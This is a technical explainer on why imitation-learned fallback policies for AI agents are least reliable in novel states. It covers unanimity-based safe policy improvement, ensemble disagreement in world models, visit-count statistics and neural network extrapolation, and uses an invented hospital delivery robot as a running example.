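# Why imitation-learned fallbacks are least reliable in novel situations

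## What is a learned fallback, and when does an agent use it?

A fallback, or default, is the policy an AI agent follows when it has no sufficient reason to follow a plan of its own. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. Engineers can write some fallbacks by hand, such as "brake to a halt". For harder tasks, they may create a learned fallback by recording what a competent person does in many situations and using machine learning to fit a policy to the records. A learned fallback is meant to make the agent behave roughly as a person would when the agent itself doesn't know what to do.

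Economics has a precise version of the idea that ignorance should send a decision-maker back to a default. In 1921 Frank Knight separated risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they do not. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002), first circulated in 1986, turned this distinction into a formal theory. Standard theories of choice assume that preferences are complete, meaning that a person offered any two gambles either prefers one or finds them equally good. Bewley drops that assumption and keeps most of the others. His first theorem shows that the person's beliefs then take the form of a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. The person prefers gamble x to gamble y exactly when x has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. If x has the higher expected value under some distributions and y under others, the two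 are incomparable.

Suppose a ticket pays £1 if it rains tomorrow, and a person's distributions put the chance of rain anywhere from 30% to 60%. Buying the ticket for 25p is better than not trading under every distribution, and so is selling it for 65p. At 45p the person has no preference between trading and not trading.

The theorem doesn't determine what this person will do at 45p, and Bewley concedes that choices between incomparable options would be arbitrary without a further assumption. He therefore assumes inertia, meaning that there is a status quo and a person accepts an alternative only if they prefer it to the status quo. So the person doesn't trade at 45p. Rationality does not require inertia, and Bewley grants that choosing an option incomparable to the status quo would be equally rational. But inertia is consistent with rationality, and it protects the person from a "money pump",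 a cycle of swaps that leaves them a little poorer on each round. In the version of the assumption closest to the problem of AI agents, one of three Bewley offers, an unforeseen option appears and the status quo is whatever the person had already planned to do.

### The unanimity rule

In an AI agent, world models take the place of Bewley's probability distributions. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model as a model that builds an internal estimate of the current state and predicts what will follow from a given action, including rewards and safety costs. A planner is the part of the agent that runs such a model forward on candidate actions and compares the predicted results. Limited evidence rarely rules out all but one model, and the models not yet ruled out form the plausible set, M.

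Write V_m(a) for the value that model m assigns to taking action a, and V_m(d) for the value that it assigns to the default d. The unanimity rule is then:

**Depart from d to a only if V_m(a) > V_m(d) for every m in M.**

A single model that rates the default as highly as the plan is enough to keep the default in place.

In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) look for the policy with the largest worst-case margin over a baseline across all the models in an "uncertainty set". The baseline's margin over itself is always zero, so the planner can choose it when no other policy has a better worst case. If the true dynamics lie in the set, the chosen policy does at least as well as the baseline.

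It matters that the unanimity rule compares the plan and the default within each model. A more common test compares the plan's worst return across all models with the default's best. Suppose the plan earns 10 and the default 8 on a dry road, and they earn 4 and 2 on ice. The plan is better by 2 in both cases, so the unanimity rule permits it. The cruder test compares 4 with 8 and rejects it. Petrik and colleagues point out that even the default may fail that test against itself, which here would mean comparing 2 with 8.

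Their paper also gives an example where unanimity is stricter than necessary. The baseline earns 2 in one model and 1 in another. One alternative earns 3 and 1, and another earns 2 and 2. Each alternative improves on the baseline in one model but only ties in the other, so neither passes. Yet choosing between them by coin toss beats the baseline by half a point on average in both models. An agent that tests actions one at a time will miss this and stay with the baseline.

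An exact solution is computationally intractable in general, so later work often replaces the full comparison with a simple count. The SPIBB algorithm, from *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017), copies the baseline's behaviour for any action that appears too few times in the data for a given state, and optimises freely elsewhere. The same logic appears in statistics, where the optimal treatment rule in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) keeps the existing decision whenever the range of plausible effects includes zero.

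All of these guarantees are relative to the default, so an agent that never does worse than a reckless default may still be reckless. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) point out in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that SPIBB critically assumes the baseline is safe, because the algorithm does not improve on it everywhere.

### Where the default comes from

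Some cautious rules need no default. For example, an agent could choose the action with the highest worst-case expected value, a rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatized in 1989. That rule ranks every pair of actions. Unanimity leaves many pairs unranked, so the agent needs a default for when it can't rank its options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) analyses an AI that may defer to a human and has incomplete preferences. When its options are incomparable, the AI stays undecided and takes no action.

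Doing nothing can be dangerous for a machine that is already moving. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that inaction would be a safe default for a cleaning robot, but a car on a motorway will probably crash if its driver does nothing. They consider having experts design a safe policy instead, but judge that this takes a long time and is not always feasible. They describe designing a safe default for tasks that need continuous control as an open problem.

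Engineers have good reason to write a safe backup when they can. The long-established Simplex architecture, which *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends, pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simple one that engineers can verify, and switches to the simple one as the system nears an unsafe region. This works well when one short routine is safe almost everywhere. It is much harder to write a safe action for every state a robot might meet in a building full of people, doors and equipment.

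Often, though, a person already does the job tolerably well, and the obvious choice is to copy that person. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) observe that in medicine and dialogue systems, the logs commonly show what a human saw and did, but the policy behind those choices is unavailable. They therefore estimate the policy from the logs and use the estimate as the default. A learned fallback need not imitate a human. The walking robot in *PROOF* (2026) learns from a teacher policy how to act without vision, and a learned gate switches it to that behaviour when its camera images become unfamiliar.

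Imitation learning means fitting a policy, called the imitator, to a demonstrator's behaviour. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes teleoperation, a common way of gathering the data. A person steers the machine with a keyboard or joystick, and at each time step the system records the state and the action the person chose, but not their reasons for choosing it. Behaviour cloning then uses supervised learning to adjust the imitator until its outputs on the recorded states match the recorded actions as closely as possible.

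When there are only a few distinct states, an agent can learn to imitate a demonstrator by counting. Simão and colleagues set the imitator's probability of taking an action in a state to the number of times the demonstrator took it there, divided by the number of visits to that state. If a driver turned left on 30 of 40 visits to a junction, the imitator turns left there with probability 0.75. The accuracy of this estimate depends on coverage, meaning how often the data contain a given state, or a given action in that state. The estimate is reasonable with 40 visits but poor with 2. With no visits, the formula divides by zero, so Simão and colleagues have the imitator pick an action uniformly at random.

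Falling back on a human and falling back on a learned copy of the human are different defaults with different risks. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) discusses a proposal by Kosoy to judge an agent against one that always delegates to the human. The default there is a living person, as it is for the agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), which defers to a mentor. A living person can think about a situation that appears in no log, while an imitator can use only what it learned in training.

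Simão and colleagues quantify this difference by splitting the final policy's gain over the human into its gain over the copy and the copy's gain over the human, which is usually a loss. A comparison against the default controls only the gain over the copy. The bound on the copy's error shrinks as more runs are recorded, but making the algorithm more cautious does not reduce it.

In their tests on a simulated helicopter, the original policy averaged a score of 2.27. A neural network cloned from 10,000 recorded steps averaged 1.88, and one cloned from 3,000 steps averaged 1.47. Yet with the cloned network as its default and 10,000 steps of data, a softer variant of SPIBB averaged 3.30, well above the original policy. The helicopter flew in the same simulated world that had produced the logs, so these results are evidence about copying from limited data and have little bearing on what a copy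 does after the world has changed.

### A delivery robot

In an invented example, a hospital wants a robot to carry medicines between wards. A human driver steers it remotely for some weeks, and the engineers use the logs to train both an imitator and a set of world models. The logs contain 400 visits to the main corridor, 25 to a ramp, 4 to a loading dock and none to a flooded corridor, because no corridor flooded during that time.

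The engineers cannot list every world model that is consistent with the logs, so they usually train an ensemble of several models on the same data and treat these as a sample of the plausible set. The spread among the models' predictions is called ensemble disagreement. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the members converge on the same predictions where they have data and diverge elsewhere. Disagreement is therefore a proxy for ignorance, as the survey *World Models* (2026) puts it, but an imperfect one. In experiments reported in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), disagreement tracked prediction error fairly well in situations typical of the task (a correlation of 0.678), but the result under random behaviour was inconclusive (0.027).

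Suppose the robot has three models, A, B and C, and meets two situations. In the main corridor, someone has parked a trolley. The imitator would wait behind it, as the driver usually did, and the planner would overtake. In the flooded corridor, the imitator would drive on at normal speed, and the planner would turn back and take the lift. The table gives the value of each option under each model, in arbitrary points.

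| World model | Trolley: overtake (plan) | Trolley: wait (default) | Flood: turn back (plan) | Flood: drive on (default) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 5 | −20 |
| C | 7 | 4 | 5 | −50 |

At the trolley, the plan to overtake scores higher under all three models, by 3, 2 and 3 points. Because the models agree, the robot overtakes without using its learned fallback, even though it has human driving from 400 visits to this corridor to imitate.

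The models disagree about the flood. Under model A, the water is a harmless film and the detour wastes time. Under B, the wheels lose their grip, and under C, water reaches the battery. Turning back scores 25 points better than driving on under B and 55 better under C. But it scores 3 worse under A, so the robot is not permitted to turn back and drives into the water at normal speed. An agent that chose by worst case would have turned back, because the worst score is 5 for turning back and −50 for driving on.

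The unanimity rule places the burden of proof on departing from the default, however dangerous the default may be. This might be sensible with the driver at the controls, since a driver who saw the water would probably stop and call someone, but it causes trouble when the default is a policy trained without any examples of floods.

An agent that uses its fallback when its models disagree may use it very often in complicated surroundings. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes tests of a robot arm with UNISafe, a method that switches to a safety policy when ensemble disagreement is high. UNISafe had the lowest failure rate of the methods compared when conditions changed after training, but it switched so often that the robot stalled and frequently left its task unfinished. That safety policy erred on the side of caution, but an imitation-learned fallback may not do so in states missing from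 its training data.

The flooded corridor is a convenient example because the same logs left the models uncertain and contained nothing for the imitator to copy. Does the unanimity rule generally give control to the imitator in the states where the imitator is least reliable? If so, how much can more demonstrations or a live human improve the fallback?

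## Why do world models disagree in the states where the imitator has least data?

When engineers train an imitator and a set of world models on the same logs, both lack data on any state missing from those logs. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) build a proof on this fact in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. They point out that in a state that never came up in training, any learner has no information about what the expert would do or what any action would lead to, so it has to act arbitrarily.

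The flooded corridor is an extreme case because it has no visits. Among states with at least a few visits, the world models disagree more where there are fewer visits, and simple statistics show how strong this relationship is.

### Two estimates from the same counts

In a world with finitely many states and actions, let N(s) be the number of times the demonstrator visits state s in the logs, and let N(s,a) be the number of times the demonstrator takes action a there. Each visit involves exactly one action, so N(s) is the sum of N(s,a) over all actions.

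The imitator estimates the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s as N(s,a)/N(s). A world model that also learns by counting estimates the probability that a leads from s to s′ as N(s,a,s′)/N(s,a), where N(s,a,s′) is the number of times a led from s to s′. N(s,a) is the numerator of the imitator's estimate and the denominator of the world model's.

Both estimates are proportions. A proportion from N independent observations has a standard error (its typical distance from the truth) of √(p(1−p)/N), where p is the true probability. Uncertainty about what the demonstrator does in s therefore shrinks as 1/√N(s), and uncertainty about the effect of action a in s shrinks as 1/√N(s,a). Since N(s,a) cannot exceed N(s), both estimates are imprecise in a state with few visits.

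Suppose the hospital driver takes a usual action on 90% of visits to each place and one particular alternative on the other 10%, and each action has its intended effect 90% of the time. The table gives the standard error of each estimate, calculated from the average number of times each action would appear.

| Place | Visits | Driver's choice | Effect of usual action | Effect of rare action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
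| Main corridor | 400 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.047 |
| Ramp | 25 | 0.06 | 0.063 | 0.19 |
| Loading dock | 4 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.47 |

Every error is ten times larger at the loading dock than in the main corridor. The error for the rare action is three times that for the usual one, because the logs contain a ninth as many examples of it. The figure of 0.47 makes the world models look more accurate than they are, since four visits yield only 0.4 trials of the rare action on average. There is a 0.9⁴, or about 66%, chance that four visits yield none, which leaves the models with no examples of that action to learn from.

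Uncertainty affects the unanimity rule only if it is large enough to change which option looks better. Suppose the intended effect is worth 10 points and anything else is worth 0, and the planner would take the rare action while the imitator would take the usual one. The standard error of the difference between their chances of success is 0.05 in the main corridor, 0.2 on the ramp and 0.5 at the loading dock. If the plausible set includes every difference within two standard errors of the estimate, the plan must look better than the default by roughly 1 point in the corridor, 4 on the ramp and 10 at the dock. Because 10 points is the largest possible gap, effectively no plan can be approved at the dock, and the imitator takes over where it has only four visits to copy.

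I derived all of this by assuming that the observations are independent, that the imitator and the world models learn from the same logs, and that none of them generalizes from one state to another. I chose two standard errors to illustrate the arithmetic, and real algorithms tend to be much more cautious.

*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) gives an error margin from UCRL2, an established reinforcement learning algorithm. Each estimated probability may be wrong by up to √(14|S| log(2|A||T|/γ) / N(s,a)), where |S|, |A| and |T| are the numbers of states, actions and transitions, and γ is the permitted chance of error. In a toy world with 10 states, 4 actions, 100 transitions and a γ of 5%, the margin at 400 visits is 1.84, which rules nothing out because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. The margin shrinks at the same 1/√N(s,a) rate as before, but an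 agent that used it would fall back almost everywhere, including in the main corridor, where the imitator is good. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* similarly reports that, in all its experiments, the worst-case error bound over states and actions was too wide to exclude anything, so its algorithm lets engineers choose the minimum visit count.

Very small samples cause the opposite problem. The standard error depends on the true probability p, which the agent can only estimate. If the driver happens to take the usual action on all four visits to the dock, the estimate of p is 1 and the formula gives an error of zero. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (2020) guards against this with a margin that includes an extra term. The term shrinks as 1/N and doesn't depend on how varied the sample was, so four identical observations still leave a wide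 margin.

The gradual link also depends on the demonstrator's actions varying somewhat. If the driver always does the same thing in a given state, the imitator can copy it after a single visit. Rajaraman and colleagues show that the average error rate of behaviour cloning is then of order |S|/N, where N is the number of recorded runs, and that the errors all come from states the runs missed. For an expert whose actions vary, the error in the imitator's estimate of the action probabilities shrinks only as √(|A|/N). With a consistent driver, the world models might still disagree after three visits to a state where the imitator already makes no mistakes, so the two weaknesses would coincide only in states with no visits.

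### Unfamiliar states and untried alternatives

N(s,a) can be small because the demonstrator rarely visited s, or because the demonstrator visited s often but rarely chose a. The world models may disagree about a in both cases, but the imitator is weak only if s itself is unfamiliar.

Suppose the driver never reversed in 400 visits to the main corridor. The world models have no data on reversing there, so they may disagree about whether the robot would hit someone. But for the imitator, those 400 visits are good evidence that the driver would not reverse. If the driver reversed on 0.75% of visits, the chance of seeing no examples in 400 would be only about 5%. If the planner proposes reversing and the world models disagree, the robot falls back on the behaviour it has most data for.

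Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, which trains policies from fixed logs, make a similar distinction. *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL* (2025) defines an out-of-distribution action as one that the recorded policy does not choose in a particular state, even if it is common in other states. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* that the field has concentrated on these actions and paid too little attention to unfamiliar states, where an agent's behaviour can become uncontrolled. Copying the demonstrator is a reasonable way to handle untried actions but works poorly in unfamiliar states, so these states are also the greater worry for a learned fallback.

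*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested world models on familiar states and actions in unfamiliar combinations. In Push-T, one of the training tasks, an agent has to push a block into position, and the recordings nearly always show it moving closer when it is far from the block. The test task, Avoid-T, requires the agent to stay away from the block. The individual positions and movements all fall within the range of the training data, yet a world model trained on Push-T performed poorly. Prediction and planning got worse on such tasks even when the models received the exact positions of objects instead of images, so poor vision can't be the whole explanation. According to the paper, models that agree on the combinations in their training data can also disagree on new ones.

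Disagreement can also come from later states, because V_m(a) includes everything that follows from a. Suppose the robot is in the main corridor and the planner proposes a shortcut through a basement that appears nowhere in the logs. The models disagree about the basement, so the robot rejects the shortcut while it is still in the corridor. It then copies the driver there, where it has 400 examples, and doesn't have to rely on the imitator in the basement.

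In a finite world, an agent can distinguish an untried action from an unfamiliar state by checking N(s) as well as N(s,a). Suppose a SPIBB agent requires 20 examples of an action before departing from the default. On the average counts used above, both actions meet this threshold in the main corridor, with 360 and 40 examples. Only the usual action meets it on the ramp. Neither meets it at the loading dock, so the agent copies the imitator completely. A low N(s) would show that the dock itself is unfamiliar and that the imitator may be unreliable there.

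Counting how often each state appears in the training data is harder with camera images, since no two are identical and nearly every state has a count of zero or one. Engineers need to measure similarity instead, and they can't tell from ensemble disagreement alone whether the state or the action is unfamiliar. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* varied the two separately and found that disagreement predicted error less well as either moved away from the training data.

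### World models with more data than the imitator

The derivation assumed that the world models and the imitator learn from the same logs, but world models can also learn from data that would be useless to an imitator. For example, a recording of a robot hitting a wall can teach a world model about walls, even though the robot shouldn't imitate it. If the world models learn from a much larger collection of such recordings, their counts may be high in states where the demonstrator's count is low.

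Chang, Uehara and colleagues used this idea to improve imitation itself in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (2021). For each of five simulated robots, they trained an ensemble of world models on a million steps from a mediocre policy whose score was between 25% and 66% of the expert's. Their method, MILO, then used the ensemble to find a policy that matched a very small set of expert examples, with a penalty for entering regions where the models disagreed. For the simulated humanoid, the set contained only 100 state-action pairs. MILO outperformed behaviour cloning on all five robots and came close to the expert on three.

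MILO doesn't use the unanimity rule, so these results are indirect evidence about learned fallbacks. But they show that world models can be accurate enough for planning when there are too few demonstrations for an ordinary clone to work. In an agent that used the rule, models like these could all rate a plan above the imitator's action, and the agent would then follow the plan where the imitator was weakest.

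However, the additional data must cover the right states. When Chang and colleagues replaced the mediocre policy that collected this data with one about half as good, MILO's score on the simulated HalfCheetah fell from 96% of the expert's to 1%. On the simulated Ant, the same change barely lowered the score (102% to 99%), though data from a random policy reduced it to 21%.

Some engineers deliberately collect failures to train world models. *WorldGuide* (2026) uses expert runs and failed ones, which come from disturbing a simulator and from partly trained policies that missed a grasp or let go too early. But varied training data for some tasks may not make a model accurate on others. *Dream to Remember* (2026) tested a world model by training one policy on 50 real demonstrations and another on the model's replays of the same demonstrations. The model was faithful on the four groups of tasks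 used to fine-tune it, but could not serve as a simulator for a group outside its training data.

Rajaraman and colleagues analyse the limiting case in which the learner knows the dynamics exactly, so world models could not disagree about them. Even then, in the worst case, any imitator falls short of the expert by at least the order of |S|H/N, where H is the number of steps in a run, because knowing what each action does is not enough to work out which action the expert would have chosen.

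### Demonstrators with simple rules

Counting visits treats every state as a separate problem, so it is too pessimistic if the demonstrator follows a simple rule. For example, if the driver stops whenever something is within a metre of the robot, examples from the main corridor can teach the imitator to do the same in a corridor it has never entered. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) studies a formal version, the "linear-expert setting", in which the expert chooses actions using a weighted sum of known features. An imitator that finds the right weights can copy the expert in states that don't appear in the demonstrations.

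World models can generalise in the same way. Chang and colleagues consider dynamics that depend linearly on a list of features, φ(s,a). The uncertainty is then proportional to √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ), where Σ summarises the combinations of features in the data. It is small if the data vary a lot in the direction of φ, even if the exact state and action never occurred. In the special case where every state-action pair has its own feature, nothing generalises, Σ is a table of visit counts, and the formula reduces to about 1/√N(s,a), as in the visit-count derivation.

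Outside that special case, the imitator and the world models can be uncertain in different states, because the demonstrator's rule and the physics may depend on different features. It may be hard to predict how wheels grip a wet floor, but easy to learn that the driver stops whenever the floor looks odd. In a flood, the world models would then disagree, but the imitator would correctly stop. In an empty car park, the physics is simple, so the world models would agree. But the driver's route might depend on habits that a few recordings don't reveal, so the imitator could get it wrong.

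There is some evidence that hiding task information from demonstrators helps imitators generalise. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) withheld part of this information from the people giving demonstrations, which forced them to explore. Imitators trained on these "blindfolded" experts did better on unseen tasks than imitators trained on fully informed ones, both in videogames and with a real robot inserting pegs. In their analysis, the generalisation error scales with √(I/m), where I is how much the demonstrator knows about the task and m is the number of tasks demonstrated. Cutting I to a quarter should therefore help as much as demonstrating four times as many tasks.

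This is encouraging for new tasks that resemble the old ones, but less so for floods. If the driver stops for odd-looking floors but the logs contain no examples of this, an imitator could fit all the data with a rule about obstacles alone, and that rule would send the robot into the water.

### Disagreement about value

World models can predict the same outcomes but assign them different values. If the logs contain a numerical reward for each step, this disagreement also shrinks as visits accumulate. For example, Simão and colleagues define their plausible set with the same count-based error for rewards as for transitions.

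Logs of human behaviour often contain no rewards, so engineers may have to infer them from what the person did. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) notes that the same expert behaviour is typically optimal under many reward functions. Recording more of that behaviour does not necessarily narrow them down.

World models can disagree even in familiar states, where the imitator is most reliable. Suppose the driver always waits behind parked trolleys, perhaps because overtaking is dangerous or because the deliveries aren't urgent. Four hundred examples of waiting fit both explanations. The models might all predict that the robot would pass the trolley with 30 centimetres to spare, yet assign different values to passing it, and the robot would then fall back on waiting.

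Some measures of disagreement would barely reflect a difference in predicted reward. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages the variance of the ensemble's predictions over every state variable and the reward. For a robot with 45 state variables, the reward would have a weight of 1/46. An agent that acted whenever this score was low might act even when its models disagreed about whether the outcome was desirable. The unanimity rule would avoid this problem because it compares values directly.

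### Models that agree wrongly

If all the models share a mistake, the agent may never use its fallback. Suppose all three of the robot's models mistake floodwater for a shiny floor, and the planner generates a plan to speed up to save time. Every model rates the plan above the default, so the robot accelerates into the water. A better imitator would not help, because the imitator never takes control.

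Ensemble members that have a lot in common are prone to disagree too little. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined an ensemble of five world models for a four-legged robot. The models share 89% of their parameters. Their disagreement ranked errors well, but it was 8.3 times smaller than the actual error for predictions one step ahead. Singh also trained ensembles of fully separate networks, which roughly halved the ratio of error to disagreement at 100 steps, but the disagreement was still too small. A plausible set based on such an ensemble would be too narrow, so permission could be granted when a wider set would include a model that disagrees.

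Training the models separately can't remove errors that come from the data or from a limitation they all share. *Wrong Together* (2026) studied language models that simulate human users and found that 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all the simulators. That figure may not apply to robots, but in robots too, adding more models to an ensemble doesn't help expose a mistake that they all make.

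*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes how a world model's predictions can get worse while ensemble disagreement falls. The paper studies a common type of world model, which compresses camera images into an internal state and predicts how that state will change. When the model started from unfamiliar states in simulated control tasks, its predictions tended to drift back towards familiar ones. Disagreement fell even as the predicted movements got further from the real ones. If the familiar states were also high-reward states, the model overestimated future reward. The evidence for the drift comes partly from inspecting plots, and the paper presents that part as observations rather than definitive findings. Disagreement was still informative about individual steps. An agent might therefore be able to detect that its predictions are unreliable at the first step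 of a plan, but not by the fiftieth.

Theory also gives a reason to doubt that disagreement measures ignorance. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that if training fully determines the predictions of an ensemble's members, they converge and their disagreement falls below the true uncertainty. If training leaves the predictions partly open, the disagreement reflects the random numbers used to initialise the networks. In the linear case the paper analyses, doubling the scale of those numbers quadruples the ensemble's variance. Two engineers with identical logs who initialise their networks at different scales could therefore build robots that fall back at very different rates.

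Shared mistakes can also favour the default over the plan. Nam and colleagues point out that if a demonstrator nearly always takes the same action in some region, a world model can predict what happens next without using the action. Models that learn this shortcut will predict the same result for the plan as for the default. Since the unanimity rule requires the plan to be strictly better, the robot keeps to its default even though the models agree. This is fairly harmless where the shortcut arises from hundreds of consistent demonstrations, because the imitator copies the demonstrator best in those states.

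## What does an imitator do in a state it has never seen?

An imitator that learns by counting needs an explicit rule for states with no visits, so Simão and colleagues had theirs act at random in those states. A neural network needs no such rule, because it computes an output for any input of the right size. A cloned driver will produce a steering command for a flooded corridor or a photograph of a cat as readily as for the main corridor. The demonstrations don't determine the command for these unfamiliar inputs, so something else must.

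### Drift towards a constant

Many researchers believed that networks behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs, often giving wrong answers with high confidence. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more orderly pattern. As inputs moved away from the training data, the networks' outputs tended to drift towards one constant value. This value was often close to the "optimal constant solution", which is the best output for a network that has to ignore its input:

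**f\* = the f that minimises (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)**

Here y₁ to y_N are the correct outputs in the training data, and L is the loss, the penalty for errors that training minimises. If the loss is squared error, f\* is the average of the correct outputs. If the network assigns probabilities to a list of options and is trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for this task, f\* gives each option a probability equal to its share of the correct outputs in the training data.

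Kang and colleagues trained image and text networks on eight datasets with three different losses. They tested the networks on altered inputs, such as noisy images or sketches of things the networks had seen only in photographs. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the networks' outputs came to the constant.

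Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. In Kang and colleagues' explanation, training tunes the weights to a fairly small set of patterns in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the layers, and by the end the biases largely determine the output. When the researchers calculated what a network would output if the signal in a late layer were zero, the result was close to the optimal constant.

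They also analysed a simplified network whose only bias, at the end, is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples that the network only just gets right. This bias approximates the optimal constant if those borderline examples have the same mix of labels as the whole dataset, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

There were exceptions. Images of digits altered to fool the network produced stronger signals than normal images, and outputs further from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages drifted towards the constant when the photographs were blurry, but gave higher ages when they had speckled noise. Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. So the drift may not occur when an unfamiliar input happens to contain a pattern that the network responds to strongly.

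### The average driver

Kang and colleagues left imitation learning to future work, so applying their result to a model that imitates a driver is an extrapolation. Suppose engineers trained the hospital robot's imitator with squared error to output a steering angle and a speed. In the logs, the driver goes straight on 70% of time steps, turns 30° left on 15% and turns 30° right on 15%. The speed is 1 metre per second on 80% of steps, 0.5 metres per second on 15% and zero on 5%.

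The average command is to steer at 0° and drive at 0.875 metres per second. An imitator whose output had drifted all the way to this average would therefore go straight ahead at nearly full speed, whether the corridor contained water, smoke or a fallen ceiling panel. The average command is not cautious, because the driver spent most of the time driving. It may also be a command the driver never gave. If the driver had turned left on half the steps and equally sharply right on the other half, the average would still be straight ahead.

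In a state it has never seen, an imitator that chooses between "drive", "slow down" and "stop" would give each option a probability based on how often the driver chose it overall. If that gave "stop" a 5% chance and the imitator picked at random on each step, it would have about a 60% chance of not stopping within ten steps. It would never stop if it always took the most probable option.

Engineers can sometimes make the constant output a cautious one. Kang and colleagues let networks abstain from classifying an image, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained one network to predict the reward for each option. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so a network that has reverted to the averages will abstain. This network abstained more often as images became less familiar.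 An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training data, and the classifier received much less reward on unfamiliar images.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) extends the idea to language models. On unfamiliar questions, models defaulted to the kind of response that their final stage of training had encouraged for other unfamiliar questions. Depending on the reward scheme, they either guessed at random or abstained. This suggests that the hospital could help the imitator learn to stop in a flood by recording the driver stopping in a variety of other strange situations. But an imitator trained only on routine deliveries has no such examples, and driving logs often lack the rewards that Kang and colleagues' method requires.

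### Networks that do not revert to an average

Later work gives the finding some indirect support and also limits it. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) studied models that take a whole labelled table as input and predict the labels of new rows. Their method for detecting failures partly assumes that these models are less certain about rows unlike those in the table. Drift towards the overall frequencies would make a model less certain, but other things could too.

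Some networks do the opposite and give more and more extreme outputs. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that, for some training sets, the expected output of a common type of infinitely wide network grows without limit as inputs move away from the data. Adding one layer normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside the network, keeps the expected output bounded for every training set. In small experiments with a single input variable, ordinary networks continued the trend they had reached at the edge of the data, while normalised ones levelled off. Kang and colleagues limited their hypothesis to inputs with many dimensions, such as images, so the two results are compatible.

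Runaway outputs are dangerous. Ziomek and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that receives extreme voltages because its camera picks up unusually bright pixels. Engineers can catch a steering angle of 400° with a simple limit, but a monitor that checked only the command would not flag an instruction to drive straight ahead at 0.875 metres per second, even if that command were wrong.

A diffusion policy, a popular kind of robot imitator, can respond differently again, by replaying actions from its training data. It generates a sequence of actions by starting with random numbers and removing noise in steps. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup. They then moved the cup to new places, added distracting objects and showed the robot pictures of a cat and a dog. In every case, it almost exactly replayed a sequence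 from its training data, and on unfamiliar images it usually replayed the same one or two. The researchers attribute this to training a very large network on few demonstrations, and think much larger datasets might produce real generalisation. A hospital robot using a diffusion policy might respond to a flood by repeating a left turn recorded at a different junction.

### Causal confusion

An imitator can also go wrong by learning the wrong reason for the demonstrator's choices. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two models trained to copy a driver. One sees only the road, so it has to learn to brake for pedestrians. The other also sees the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. This second model drives worse despite having more information, because it can predict the recorded braking very well from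 the light and so learns to brake only when the light is already on.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by showing the imitator the demonstrator's previous action. Imitators given this extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, it made the imitator better at predicting the expert's moves in demonstrations it had not trained on, but worse at playing. They cite the same pattern in earlier work on simulated driving, where an imitator that could see the car's recent path predicted the driver's actions better but averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 for one that could not.

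Causal confusion is therefore hard to detect from the logs. An imitator that relies on a cue makes the right choices as long as the cue accompanies the real cause. Suppose the driver slowed down on wet hospital floors because of the water, and a cleaner had always put out a yellow sign there. An imitator that slows down for yellow signs will pass every test on the recorded data, but it won't slow down in a flood where there is no sign. Counting visits might not help either, since a wet corridor without a sign can look very much like a dry one.

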